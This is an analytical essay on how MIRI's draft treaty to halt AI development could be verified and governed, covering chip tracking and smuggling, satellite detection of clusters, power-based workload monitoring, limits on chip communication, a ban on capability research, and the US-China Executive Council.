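Smugglers have already defeated one of the checks that the treaty would use. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee describes how some of them copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other servers for inspectors to find. A register of serial numbers would need inspectors who examine the chips themselves, or a mark that is harder to forge. Compensation might persuade many owners of smuggled chips to declare them, if they did not expect to be punished for buying them.

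China makes its own AI chips, and the coalition can't rely on TSMC's records to count them. Foreign inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories, and the United States would have to trust what they found. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of AI computing power in China by the end of 2025, at least by the chips' rated speed. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, although Epoch AI says that many have defects and that the supply is scattered among developers.

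### What satellites can and cannot find

Whether a country could hide a cluster depends mostly on the cluster's size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most undisguised sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, although the building may be small. Only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so a small building with one stands out. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

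Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program classified satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and spy agencies may do better than public researchers. But Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a government that tried hard to conceal a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

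MIRI similarly considers clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and 10,000 probably fairly easy, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The smallest clusters that satellites can reveal are therefore about 600 times the limit of 16 chips. To find clusters between those sizes, governments would have to rely on reports, sales records and informants. These could work well against a company hiding chips from its own government but are much less reliable when the government itself is hiding them.

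A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need little more than a day to train a model that broke the ban, but about 19 months to repeat Grok 4, the largest known training run. A secret project of that size would therefore not soon pass existing frontier models, unless its researchers had found much better methods. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could repeat Grok 4 in two months.

Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspections for hidden clusters become less useful as this kind of training improves. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners would still help. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), likewise want governments to track chips rather than data centers. They note that about 500 data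 centers already have more than 10 megawatts of power, so a developer could put AI chips in some of them without building anything new.

### Whether old chips are worth finding

One objection to the search is that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, so governments could avoid much intrusive searching by tracking only new chips and waiting for the old ones to wear out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were less than a year old. It also estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales in 2026 kept to that rate, they would add around 33 million more H100-equivalents. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the power of 2 million H100s. At that rate of growth, a million missing chips would fall from 5% of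 the world's stock to about 2% in a year.

MIRI replies that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is right for a treaty with a fixed limit on training. A thousand hidden H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days whether the rest of the world has 20 million chips or 50 million. The share would matter in a race, where a country with a small fraction of the chips would fall behind, but a halt is supposed to stop everyone else from moving ahead.

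MIRI also doubts that governments could rely on owners to hand over their existing chips voluntarily. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors couldn't monitor old chips remotely either, because an owner could decline to install the necessary software update.

The objection is stronger as advice about what to do first. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. Any they missed would gradually break down or become obsolete. Because the total supply of chips is growing fast, old chips make up a shrinking share of it, and tracking new sales early would soon cover much of the total. If governments had started a register of new chips in January 2025, by December it would have covered about two-thirds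 of the world's AI computing power without any building searches.

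## Checking what the chips are used for

Once AI chips are in declared facilities, inspectors still have to find out what people do with them. The same chip can run an existing chatbot or train a new model, and both jobs consist of basic arithmetic. Article VII of MIRI's draft treaty therefore requires member countries to accept continuous on-site monitoring of how declared chips are used.

Governments could avoid having to monitor chip use by destroying all AI chips, which would also make secret projects slow and easy to detect. MIRI decided against this because people would lose AI services they already have, such as ChatGPT, and because it thinks monitoring is feasible. If the Coalition Technical Body cannot get enough assurance that chips are not doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

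This rule puts the burden of proof on the owner. The agency can close a data center without showing that anyone broke the limits, as long as it judges that nobody can tell whether they did. Owners therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but how much AI could keep running during a halt would depend on how good the monitoring is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the system to work inside declared facilities largely because of this fallback. Once the chips are in one building, the power to all of them can be cut from a single point.

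Most of the methods in Article VII appear in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher and Thiergart first published in November 2024. They estimated how long each method would take to develop:

| Method | What it shows | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Whether chips draw power | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips by hand | Whether all declared chips are present | Under 1 year |
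| Limiting communication between chips | That groups of chips cannot train a model together | Under 2 years |
| Comparing power use with earlier recordings | Whether chips are doing approved work | Under 2 years |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the owner described the work truthfully | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure devices in or beside chips | What the chips compute | 2 to 5 years |

### Inspectors and cameras

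Inspectors who are allowed to read the code can tell whether a program trains a model or only runs one, without new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for immature technology. But the code could reveal how a country builds its best models, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors live on site and have little contact with their home country. Inspectors might also struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips are running.

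Cameras and seals show whether somebody has moved chips, opened them or changed the cables, but reveal nothing about the computation. The other methods depend on cameras and seals, because a sensor is of little use if the owner can alter it unseen. The technology is routine, and nuclear inspectors already use more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

### Power and network measurements

A chip's electricity use changes with the work it does. During training, the chip regularly pauses its main calculations to update the model's weights, and its power use briefly drops. This doesn't happen during inference.

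Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings alone would expose a government determined to disguise training. They proposed that inspectors first watch the chips do approved work and record their power use. Later, the inspectors could look for departures from that recording without seeing any code. The idea was untested in 2024, but researchers have since tried both approaches.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their program told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that it had not learned from. They then disguised training in four ways and tested whether the program could detect it under each disguise after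 learning from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An additional rule raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule after seeing the fourth disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would handle a new disguise.

Scher and Thiergart's proposed method did better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave a program recordings of permitted work only, so it had to flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained disguised training. When it ran continuously, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, usually within a few seconds.

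The test used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. If a recording leaves out some of that work, constant false alarms usually reveal the mistake. But Kimpson found that flawed recordings can also make the monitor miss training without raising any alarm.

False alarms may be a larger practical problem. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that frequency a data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A run at the banned size would occupy 1,000 H100s for 12 days, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together, though neither experiment tested this.

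Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection between the data center and the outside world. It would store a digital fingerprint of all traffic, so that a secure computer could later check the records without showing their contents to inspectors. The device would make it harder to smuggle out a secretly trained model but would not directly prevent the training. Inspectors would need further devices on the connections between the chips to do that.

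### Limiting communication between chips

Article VII also lets the agency restrict how chips operate. The agency could cap their speed or limit them to number formats that suit scientific computing better than AI. The most developed proposal is to limit how much data the chips can exchange.

Developers train a large model by giving copies of it to many groups of chips. Each group works through different data and calculates how to adjust every number in the model. The groups combine their adjustments before continuing, so every few seconds each group has to send and receive about as much data as the model contains. During inference, a group only has to receive questions and send back answers.

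Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, assuming the chips were grouped into pods of 128 H100s. In training, each pod had to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. In inference, each pod would take in about 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at 17 bits per token. Training therefore required about 1.5 million times as much communication.

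| Traffic in one direction for a pod of 128 H100s | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training that needs 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 megabytes |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Running the model on text | 85 kilobytes |

The second row accounts for research into training across distant data centers, which had already found ways to exchange data less often and to compress it. The suggested limit would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold. Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking cables and switches, without reading code. They would have to allow short periods at full speed, because loading the model through such a slow connection would take 75 days.

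Several developments could narrow the gap between how much communication training and inference need. Better methods for training across distant sites would reduce the communication that training needs, which is one reason MIRI wants to ban research into them. Training may also come to consist mostly of inference, for example if models generate most of the data they learn from, and chips could do that part under the limit. Inference may also need more communication, since images and video contain much more data than text. A limit tight enough to stop training might therefore make image generators unusable.

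The limit also doesn't stop a pod from training a model by itself. At the speed MIRI assumes, 128 H100s could break the draft's ban on new models in about three months, and its ban on large modifications to existing models in nine days. Scher and Thiergart designed their example to stop much larger training runs. To enforce MIRI's thresholds, the agency would have to require smaller pods, which run large models less efficiently, or combine the limit with other checks. Even pods of 16 chips could break the ban on large modifications in 73 days, as could undeclared clusters of that size.

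### Re-running declared work

An owner could instead keep a complete record of what the chips did, including code, data and saved copies of any model in training. Inspectors would pick short segments of the work, rerun them on other computers and compare the results with the record. This takes far less computing power than the original work and can confirm almost anything about it, such as a model's design or the data it learned from.

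The other computers would have to be in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Ideally, inspectors would learn only whether the record was accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists building such facilities among the tasks still to be done.

Re-running also has to cover enough of the chips' time to show that too little was left over for a forbidden run. This is much harder under MIRI's low limits than under existing laws. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3×10^26 FLOP, roughly 300 times the banned amount, so their owner would have to account for about 99.7% of their capacity. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law, about two-thirds would be enough.

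Such precision seems unrealistic. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips actually performed 1.5×10^25. The difference is five times the limit MIRI proposes. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower limit does not by itself weaken monitoring, because inspectors would watch each chip individually. Their argument holds for switching chips off and perhaps for power sensors, but not for this kind of accounting.

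### Controls built into chips

Engineers could build the checks into the chips. A chip might count its operations, keep records of its memory for inspectors, or work only with a valid licence from a regulator. Inspectors could then monitor the chip from a distance. Article VII also lists remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if nobody could verify what they were doing.

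Remote deactivation would make the rule on unverified chips easy to enforce, but anyone who gained control of it could shut down much of the world's AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution with tools that both monitor and enforce, and suggests requiring several parties to approve their use.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. The cheapest would use counters already in the H100, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and they offer the least protection against a dishonest owner. The second would scatter about 10,000 tiny off switches across each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. The third would put a separate security processor and the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Scher and Thiergart find a version of this third design promising in the near term, because engineers could probably design and test it in under two years and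 add it to existing chips.

MIRI's estimate of two to five years for robust on-chip mechanisms comes from a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who thought less secure versions might take only months. When MIRI published its draft in November 2025, it knew of no significant progress and expected the work to take another two to five years. Replacing the old chips with enough new ones might then take about four years, although MIRI hopes that governments could upgrade existing chips in one or two.

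In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed on-chip counting of operations in a category for ideas without working prototypes. The early end of the 2024 estimate has therefore passed without a working prototype. This doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because it described how long leading chip companies would need if they did the work. For the same reason, governments can't assume the technology will be ready in 2029, when the estimate's five years end.

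External sensors have advanced further, from a proposal in 2024 to laboratory tests in 2026. Even so, Barnett and colleagues were probably too optimistic in July 2025 when they said data center controls faced no technical obstacles. Those controls included off switches, communication limits, and identifying what chips are doing from external measurements. More than a year later, Gargiulo and Kulp were still testing that last method on a single chip.

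*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining six largely independent sources of evidence to overcome such weaknesses: security features in chips, devices on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It concludes that a determined state could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal staff.

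The report is also about much larger projects than the smallest ones MIRI wants to stop. It covers thousands of chips working for several months, and 2,000 H100s would perform about ten times the banned amount of computation in two months. Even if engineers solve the problems it lists, MIRI's treaty may need methods that can detect smaller projects.

### Military and intelligence data centers

Armies and intelligence services own computers they will not want foreigners to see. Some of their sites may exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents even though they do no AI work. Article VII lets the agency treat these sites differently, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security for those who do enter. Large data centers that used to train frontier models might get closer attention than others.

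MIRI acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair. The arrangement also has a technical weakness, because a state would have good reason to put a secret project at a military site, where inspectors would have the least access. Inspectors there would have to rely on automated methods, which are the least mature part of the system.

MIRI still wants assurance that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work, and Article VII does not exempt them from the rule that unverified chips must be off. Governments could remove AI chips from buildings that don't need them and let inspectors confirm this once. A weapons laboratory that uses AI chips for physics simulations might let them be restricted to number formats that are inefficient for AI. Neither option would work for an intelligence agency that runs language models on secret documents. With present technology, it would have to let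 a rival's inspectors or sensors near those computers, or keep the chips off.

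## The ban on research that advances AI

A limit on the computation used for training would hold AI back only until researchers found ways to train more capable AI with the same amount. Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty therefore restricts research that would make AI more capable, and Article IX describes how governments would enforce the restrictions. MIRI admits that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

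### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII lists four kinds of restricted research:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would make models significantly more capable or dramatically cut the computation they need.
- Ways to train ASI on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to get around the training limits.
- Advances in making AI chips and their components.
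- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

New ways to make chips might let someone produce them outside the few factories that inspectors watch. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which would make a data center easier to hide.

MIRI says the ban would also have to cover better ways of running finished models, and that it might extend to other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to ASI. One of its examples is connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Banning connectomics could conflict with Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that simulated brains might help solve alignment.

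A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body would sort restricted research into two classes, "Controlled" and "Banned". Governments could allow Controlled research if they monitored it and let the division review it, but they would have to prevent Banned research. The draft doesn't include criteria for deciding which class a project belongs in.

Members also may not help anyone else do banned research. They may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, supply controlled tools or chips for it, or arrange collaborations. The list is long because MIRI wants each government to be responsible for its part if a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

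The draft keeps research on specific applications legal, and encourages it, as long as the work does not advance general abilities. Examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks.

### Why a limit on chips would wear out

MIRI thinks the ban is needed because better training methods would weaken the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If those methods improve threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, a model that needed 16 chips when the treaty took effect would need about five after one year and 0.6 of a chip after three. To give the same protection, governments would then have to lower the limit to 0.6 of an H100, which is roughly two to six gaming PCs.

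MIRI doubts that governments could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try. Barnett says limits on computing power would probably stop working if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If training efficiency tripled every year, a gaming PC could match the original 16 chips after about four years.

This calculation shows how quickly the protection would shrink, but not when an unmonitored cluster would become dangerous. MIRI considers models trained with 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week, harmless so far. The limit therefore starts with a safety margin of unknown size.

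Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size, which might come with little warning, would let 16 chips do the work of 115. MIRI expects there are still large improvements to find, because people learn from far less data than AI models do.

### How fast methods are improving

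The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only initial training, not post-training, which has since become much more important.

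Later estimates are higher and less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews several of them, including *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models' training computation with a score that combines many tests. That paper's main estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, but its estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold depending on the model family used. The review's author, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, guesses tenfold for all training combined, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

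The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft treaty. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he measured how quickly developers learned to match existing models with less computation. For each level of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low computation. The median improvement between 2023 and 2025 was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold improvement the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

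As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen family. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the training computation. But the results for separate levels of ability ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and that newer models often reason for longer, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. He still agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of catching up.

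The table applies each estimate to the 16-chip limit.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly improvement | Equivalent limit after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, initial training only | About 3× | 5.3 chips | 0.6 chips |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores | About 6× | 2.7 chips | 0.07 chips |
| Epoch AI, its author's guess | All training | About 10× | 1.6 chips | 0.02 chips |
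| MIRI, median | Catching up with existing models | 16× | 1 chip | 0.004 chips |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with existing models | 60× | 0.3 chips | 0.00007 chips |

The two lowest rows probably exaggerate how fast a small cluster could approach ASI. Developers often catch up through distillation, which mostly spreads abilities that already exist. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3% of the computation. During a halt, nobody could legally train a better model for others to imitate, so the catch-up rate mainly measures how soon many more people could build models as capable as existing ones.

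Some of the measured algorithmic progress may also depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers with an older design called the LSTM. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8, and at 10^16 FLOP by a factor of perhaps 20. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend gives a factor of more than 20,000. MIT FutureTech's summary of the paper, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that most of what looks like a stream of new ideas may come from using a few ideas at larger scale. If so, a cap on training would itself slow algorithmic progress, and the research ban would matter less.

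The evidence for this is limited because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the results for larger runs are extrapolated. The small savings also come from runs that an H100 could finish in seconds, so they are no reason to think improvement would be slow on 16 chips running for weeks. The largest saving came from the move to transformers, the kind of discovery Article VIII is meant to prevent.

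Better training data may account for even more of the progress than better algorithms, according to Epoch AI. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes selecting and generating data, so the ban could apply to many people besides those who design algorithms. Surge AI, which supplies training data, already had more than $1 billion in revenue. For chips, by comparison, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year. Restricting chip research would therefore probably delay progress less than restricting research on training methods, though it would also help keep chip production visible.

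### Keeping track of researchers

Somebody can develop a new training method without a large data center, so Article IX focuses on people. Each government would need an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and tells them what research is banned. The agency would punish violations and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. MIRI thinks the penalties may need to be severe, and suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

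The United States and China would also check on each other's researchers and those in other member countries. They could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields, and track their employment. They could place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect, could report secret projects. The whitelist of approved training methods would also help inspectors detect banned research.

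A researcher's home government could send an observer to interviews to protect the researcher from misconduct by foreign inspectors. But the observer's presence would make it risky for the researcher to reveal a secret program run by that government.

MIRI believes tracking is feasible because few people do this work. It estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. To get this number, it added up the contributors credited for six models or model families:

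| Model or family | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | 559 |
| GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

MIRI then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail. It thinks only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Its evidence includes an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

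Luan was describing people who can manage an enormous training run. That is probably the wrong group to count during a halt, when the treaty's problem would be people who can find a way to do without one. MIRI's estimate of 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences is a better guide to that second group, although MIRI doesn't show how it reached the figure. Interviewing all of them once a year would take about 280 interviews every working day, compared with 20 for the 5,000 company staff. Two large governments could manage either number, but they could not interview everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, a group MIRI puts in the millions or tens of millions.

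Governments might also pay researchers to do other work. As a precedent, MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. This may be MIRI's most useful historical example, since the treaty would put many AI researchers out of work and a secret program could hire them.

### Free speech and the precedents for secrecy

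In the United States, a ban on publishing and teaching research would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. MIRI cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under the act's "born secret" doctrine, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company or citizen produced it, unless officials release it.

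MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court might have settled the question, but the government dropped the case as moot. MIRI doesn't explain how its own ban would survive a similar challenge.

It points instead to other American laws that restrict research. An American company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors from disclosing or even using their inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. Until 1996, export rules also treated cryptography as a military technology. This last example gives MIRI's case little support, because the government relaxed those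 controls and strong encryption is now in everyday use.

Atomic secrecy also had a different purpose, since the US government restricted the sharing of information while its own laboratories went on developing bombs. Article VIII would stop the research in government laboratories too. AI know-how is already spread across many private companies, which MIRI admits makes a ban more difficult. Nuclear secrecy was also backed by a material barrier, since a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. The closest equivalent in AI is the supply of chips, so the atomic precedent supports MIRI's hardware controls more than its research ban.

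MIRI's other main example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The conference shows that scientists will sometimes accept limits on research when they are unsure they can contain the result. But those scientists gave up particular experiments and could carry on with the rest of their field, whereas the proposed ban would require many AI researchers to abandon their field's main goal, possibly for decades.

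MIRI expects most researchers to obey the law because they want to keep their jobs and standing. It suggests that governments start with funding and publication, which would at least make forbidden work harder to do openly.

### Deciding which projects are legal

The treaty's training limits are numerical, but Article VIII relies on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically". Suppose a hospital's researchers find a way to train a diagnostic model with a tenth of the usual computation. The treaty encourages medical research, but it also restricts this kind of advance if the method works equally well for chatbots. The researchers might not know whether it does until they had finished.

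Under MIRI's proposal, researchers could ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, and the division would adjust the ban's boundaries as it learned more. MIRI hopes the ban will do negligible harm outside AI but expects it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The Director-General could also use emergency powers to change the boundaries, so a legal project could suddenly become illegal. A researcher could ask for the rule to change, but only a government could start a formal dispute.

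The uncertainty would be especially difficult for safety researchers, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might also make it better at general tasks. Article IV's exceptions for safety evaluations concern training runs, and Article VIII's list of encouraged research doesn't mention alignment. Studying how an existing model works should usually be legal, since it need not improve the model. For work that improves both safety and general ability, the draft provides only for a ruling from the division, even though MIRI's plan depends on alignment research continuing during the halt.

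### Hidden teams and automated research

MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice a secret project with many researchers and chips, but concedes that a few people using ordinary computers to pursue a different approach to AI might escape detection. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let inspectors into classified programs. He thinks the small number of top researchers would help with detection, because rivals might notice if several of them stopped working publicly.

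The chip limits would also make secret research harder. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many new methods look good in small trials but fail in large ones. A hidden team with 16 chips might therefore be unable to find out whether a promising method works at scale. This is a real obstacle to improving present methods, but it wouldn't stop a team whose new approach needed little computation.

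Monitoring through interviews and employment records also depends on people doing the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better algorithms come mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI might automate relatively early. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once that happens. A government would no longer need to recruit scarce experts if it could run many copies of a capable model on hidden chips.

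MIRI's answer is to halt development before such models exist, since inspectors would otherwise have to police inference as well as training.

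## How the United States and China would run the agreement

MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China nearly all the decisions about whether a country has cheated, when the limits should change and which sites inspectors may enter.

### The Executive Council and its agency

Under Article III, the Executive Council at first consists of the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites and appoints the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body. The Director-General serves a four-year term, which the council can renew once or end early. Both members must agree to any new step, and each can veto the agency's decisions. If they disagree, the existing rules stay in place.

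The agency does the daily work, with separate divisions for tracking chips, monitoring their use, controlling research and pooling information about possible violations. Only the council's two members pay for the agency's regular budget. Both must approve it, so either could leave the agency without money by refusing.

MIRI kept the council small so that it could act quickly, and chose the United States and China because no AI agreement would work without them. These two may admit other members. MIRI expects the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other large powers, to join the treaty only if it serves their interests, so MIRI leaves council seats to negotiation. Each new member would bring another veto, so adding Russia, France and India to satisfy them would make agreement much harder.

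### From a suspicion to a finding

Suppose Chile suspects that a warehouse in Argentina holds 2,000 undeclared H100s. Articles X and XI set out what happens next:

1. Chile notifies Argentina and informs the Director-General and the council. Argentina must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, Chile can ask the council for help. The council can share what it knows, have the agency collect documents, or order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site.
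3. If the United States and China both approve the inspection, Argentina must open the warehouse within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. Inspectors approved by both Chile and Argentina enter the site. They tell the council only what bears on the treaty.
5. The council decides whether Argentina broke the rules. It can then require more monitoring, make Argentina give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which can include military attack.

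MIRI modelled much of this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a country ten days to explain itself. MIRI halved this to five days because AI develops quickly. The explanation and the wait for access could still take six days, and the council has no deadline for its own decisions. The 2,000 chips could finish a training run of the banned size in just under six days. Chile could save time by requesting an inspection immediately, which Article X allows if the evidence is credible.

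Inspectors could make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changed the number. The cap would be the same for a large country like China as for a small one like Luxembourg. These inspections could confirm a well-founded suspicion, but the world has too many data centers for them to replace the search for hidden chips.

### When the suspect sits on the council

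If the warehouse were in China, the inspection could go ahead only if China voted for it. China could also reject the proposed inspectors and later block a finding against itself. The United States could do the same, and either could protect an ally. MIRI notes that the council could take its recommendations to the United Nations, but both countries have a veto in the Security Council too.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow were also stricter than MIRI's draft. New START, for example, let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year without the other's permission, although only at declared sites. MIRI could strengthen its draft by giving the United States and China a similar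 quota of inspections of each other. But each would then have to open suspected military sites to its main rival at a day's notice, which might stop either from signing.

The veto matters most for secret data centers, because members have already accepted permanent monitoring at declared ones. For secret sites, each country would have to rely on its own intelligence services. Under Article X, the United States and China would each run a separate verification program, using satellites, intercepted signals and other means. All members would promise not to interfere with such monitoring or deliberately hide from it, a promise MIRI took from the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses. MIRI thinks both governments would insist on their own analysis anyway.

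Satellites could count missile silos and bomber bases for nuclear arms control, but a cluster of 1,000 chips is much harder to see. MIRI concedes that states may be unable to learn what happens inside a rival's military facilities. If American intelligence suspected that one of China's held such a cluster and China refused an inspection, Washington would learn little from the refusal, because a government protecting ordinary military secrets would refuse too. The council would be deadlocked, and the United States would have to stay in the treaty despite its suspicion, leave it or act alone.

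### Whistleblowers

MIRI hopes that people inside secret projects will report what satellites miss, since they might be afraid of ASI. Article X forbids retaliation against informants and their families and cancels confidentiality agreements that would keep them silent. Member countries must offer them asylum, travel documents and a safe route out. American precedents include a 1949 law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. MIRI also considered cash rewards, but warns that these might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

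A serious flaw in the draft is that Article X obliges the agency to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project to the agency, the report would go to Beijing. Another clause protects the engineer's identity, but the details in the report might show who could have written it. Japan's intelligence service would face the same problem if it gave the agency evidence about China. Both would be safer reporting directly to the United States, which the draft permits, but the agency would then miss some of the most valuable evidence. If China punished the engineer, the complaint would go to a council on which China has a veto.

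### Countries without a vote

Other member countries can make complaints, request inspections and suggest amendments. The council may also invite them to its discussions, but they cannot vote. Under Article XIV, the council must circulate and explain any proposed amendment. The amendment takes effect once the United States and China agree, whether or not any other country does. All members meet every three years to review how the treaty is working.

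MIRI says the need for consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure. It would stop either Washington or Beijing from weakening them alone, but the two could agree to raise the limits for a joint ASI project, and the other members could only protest or leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats countries unequally, but its members have never amended it. They adapt it through conferences where they all have to agree.

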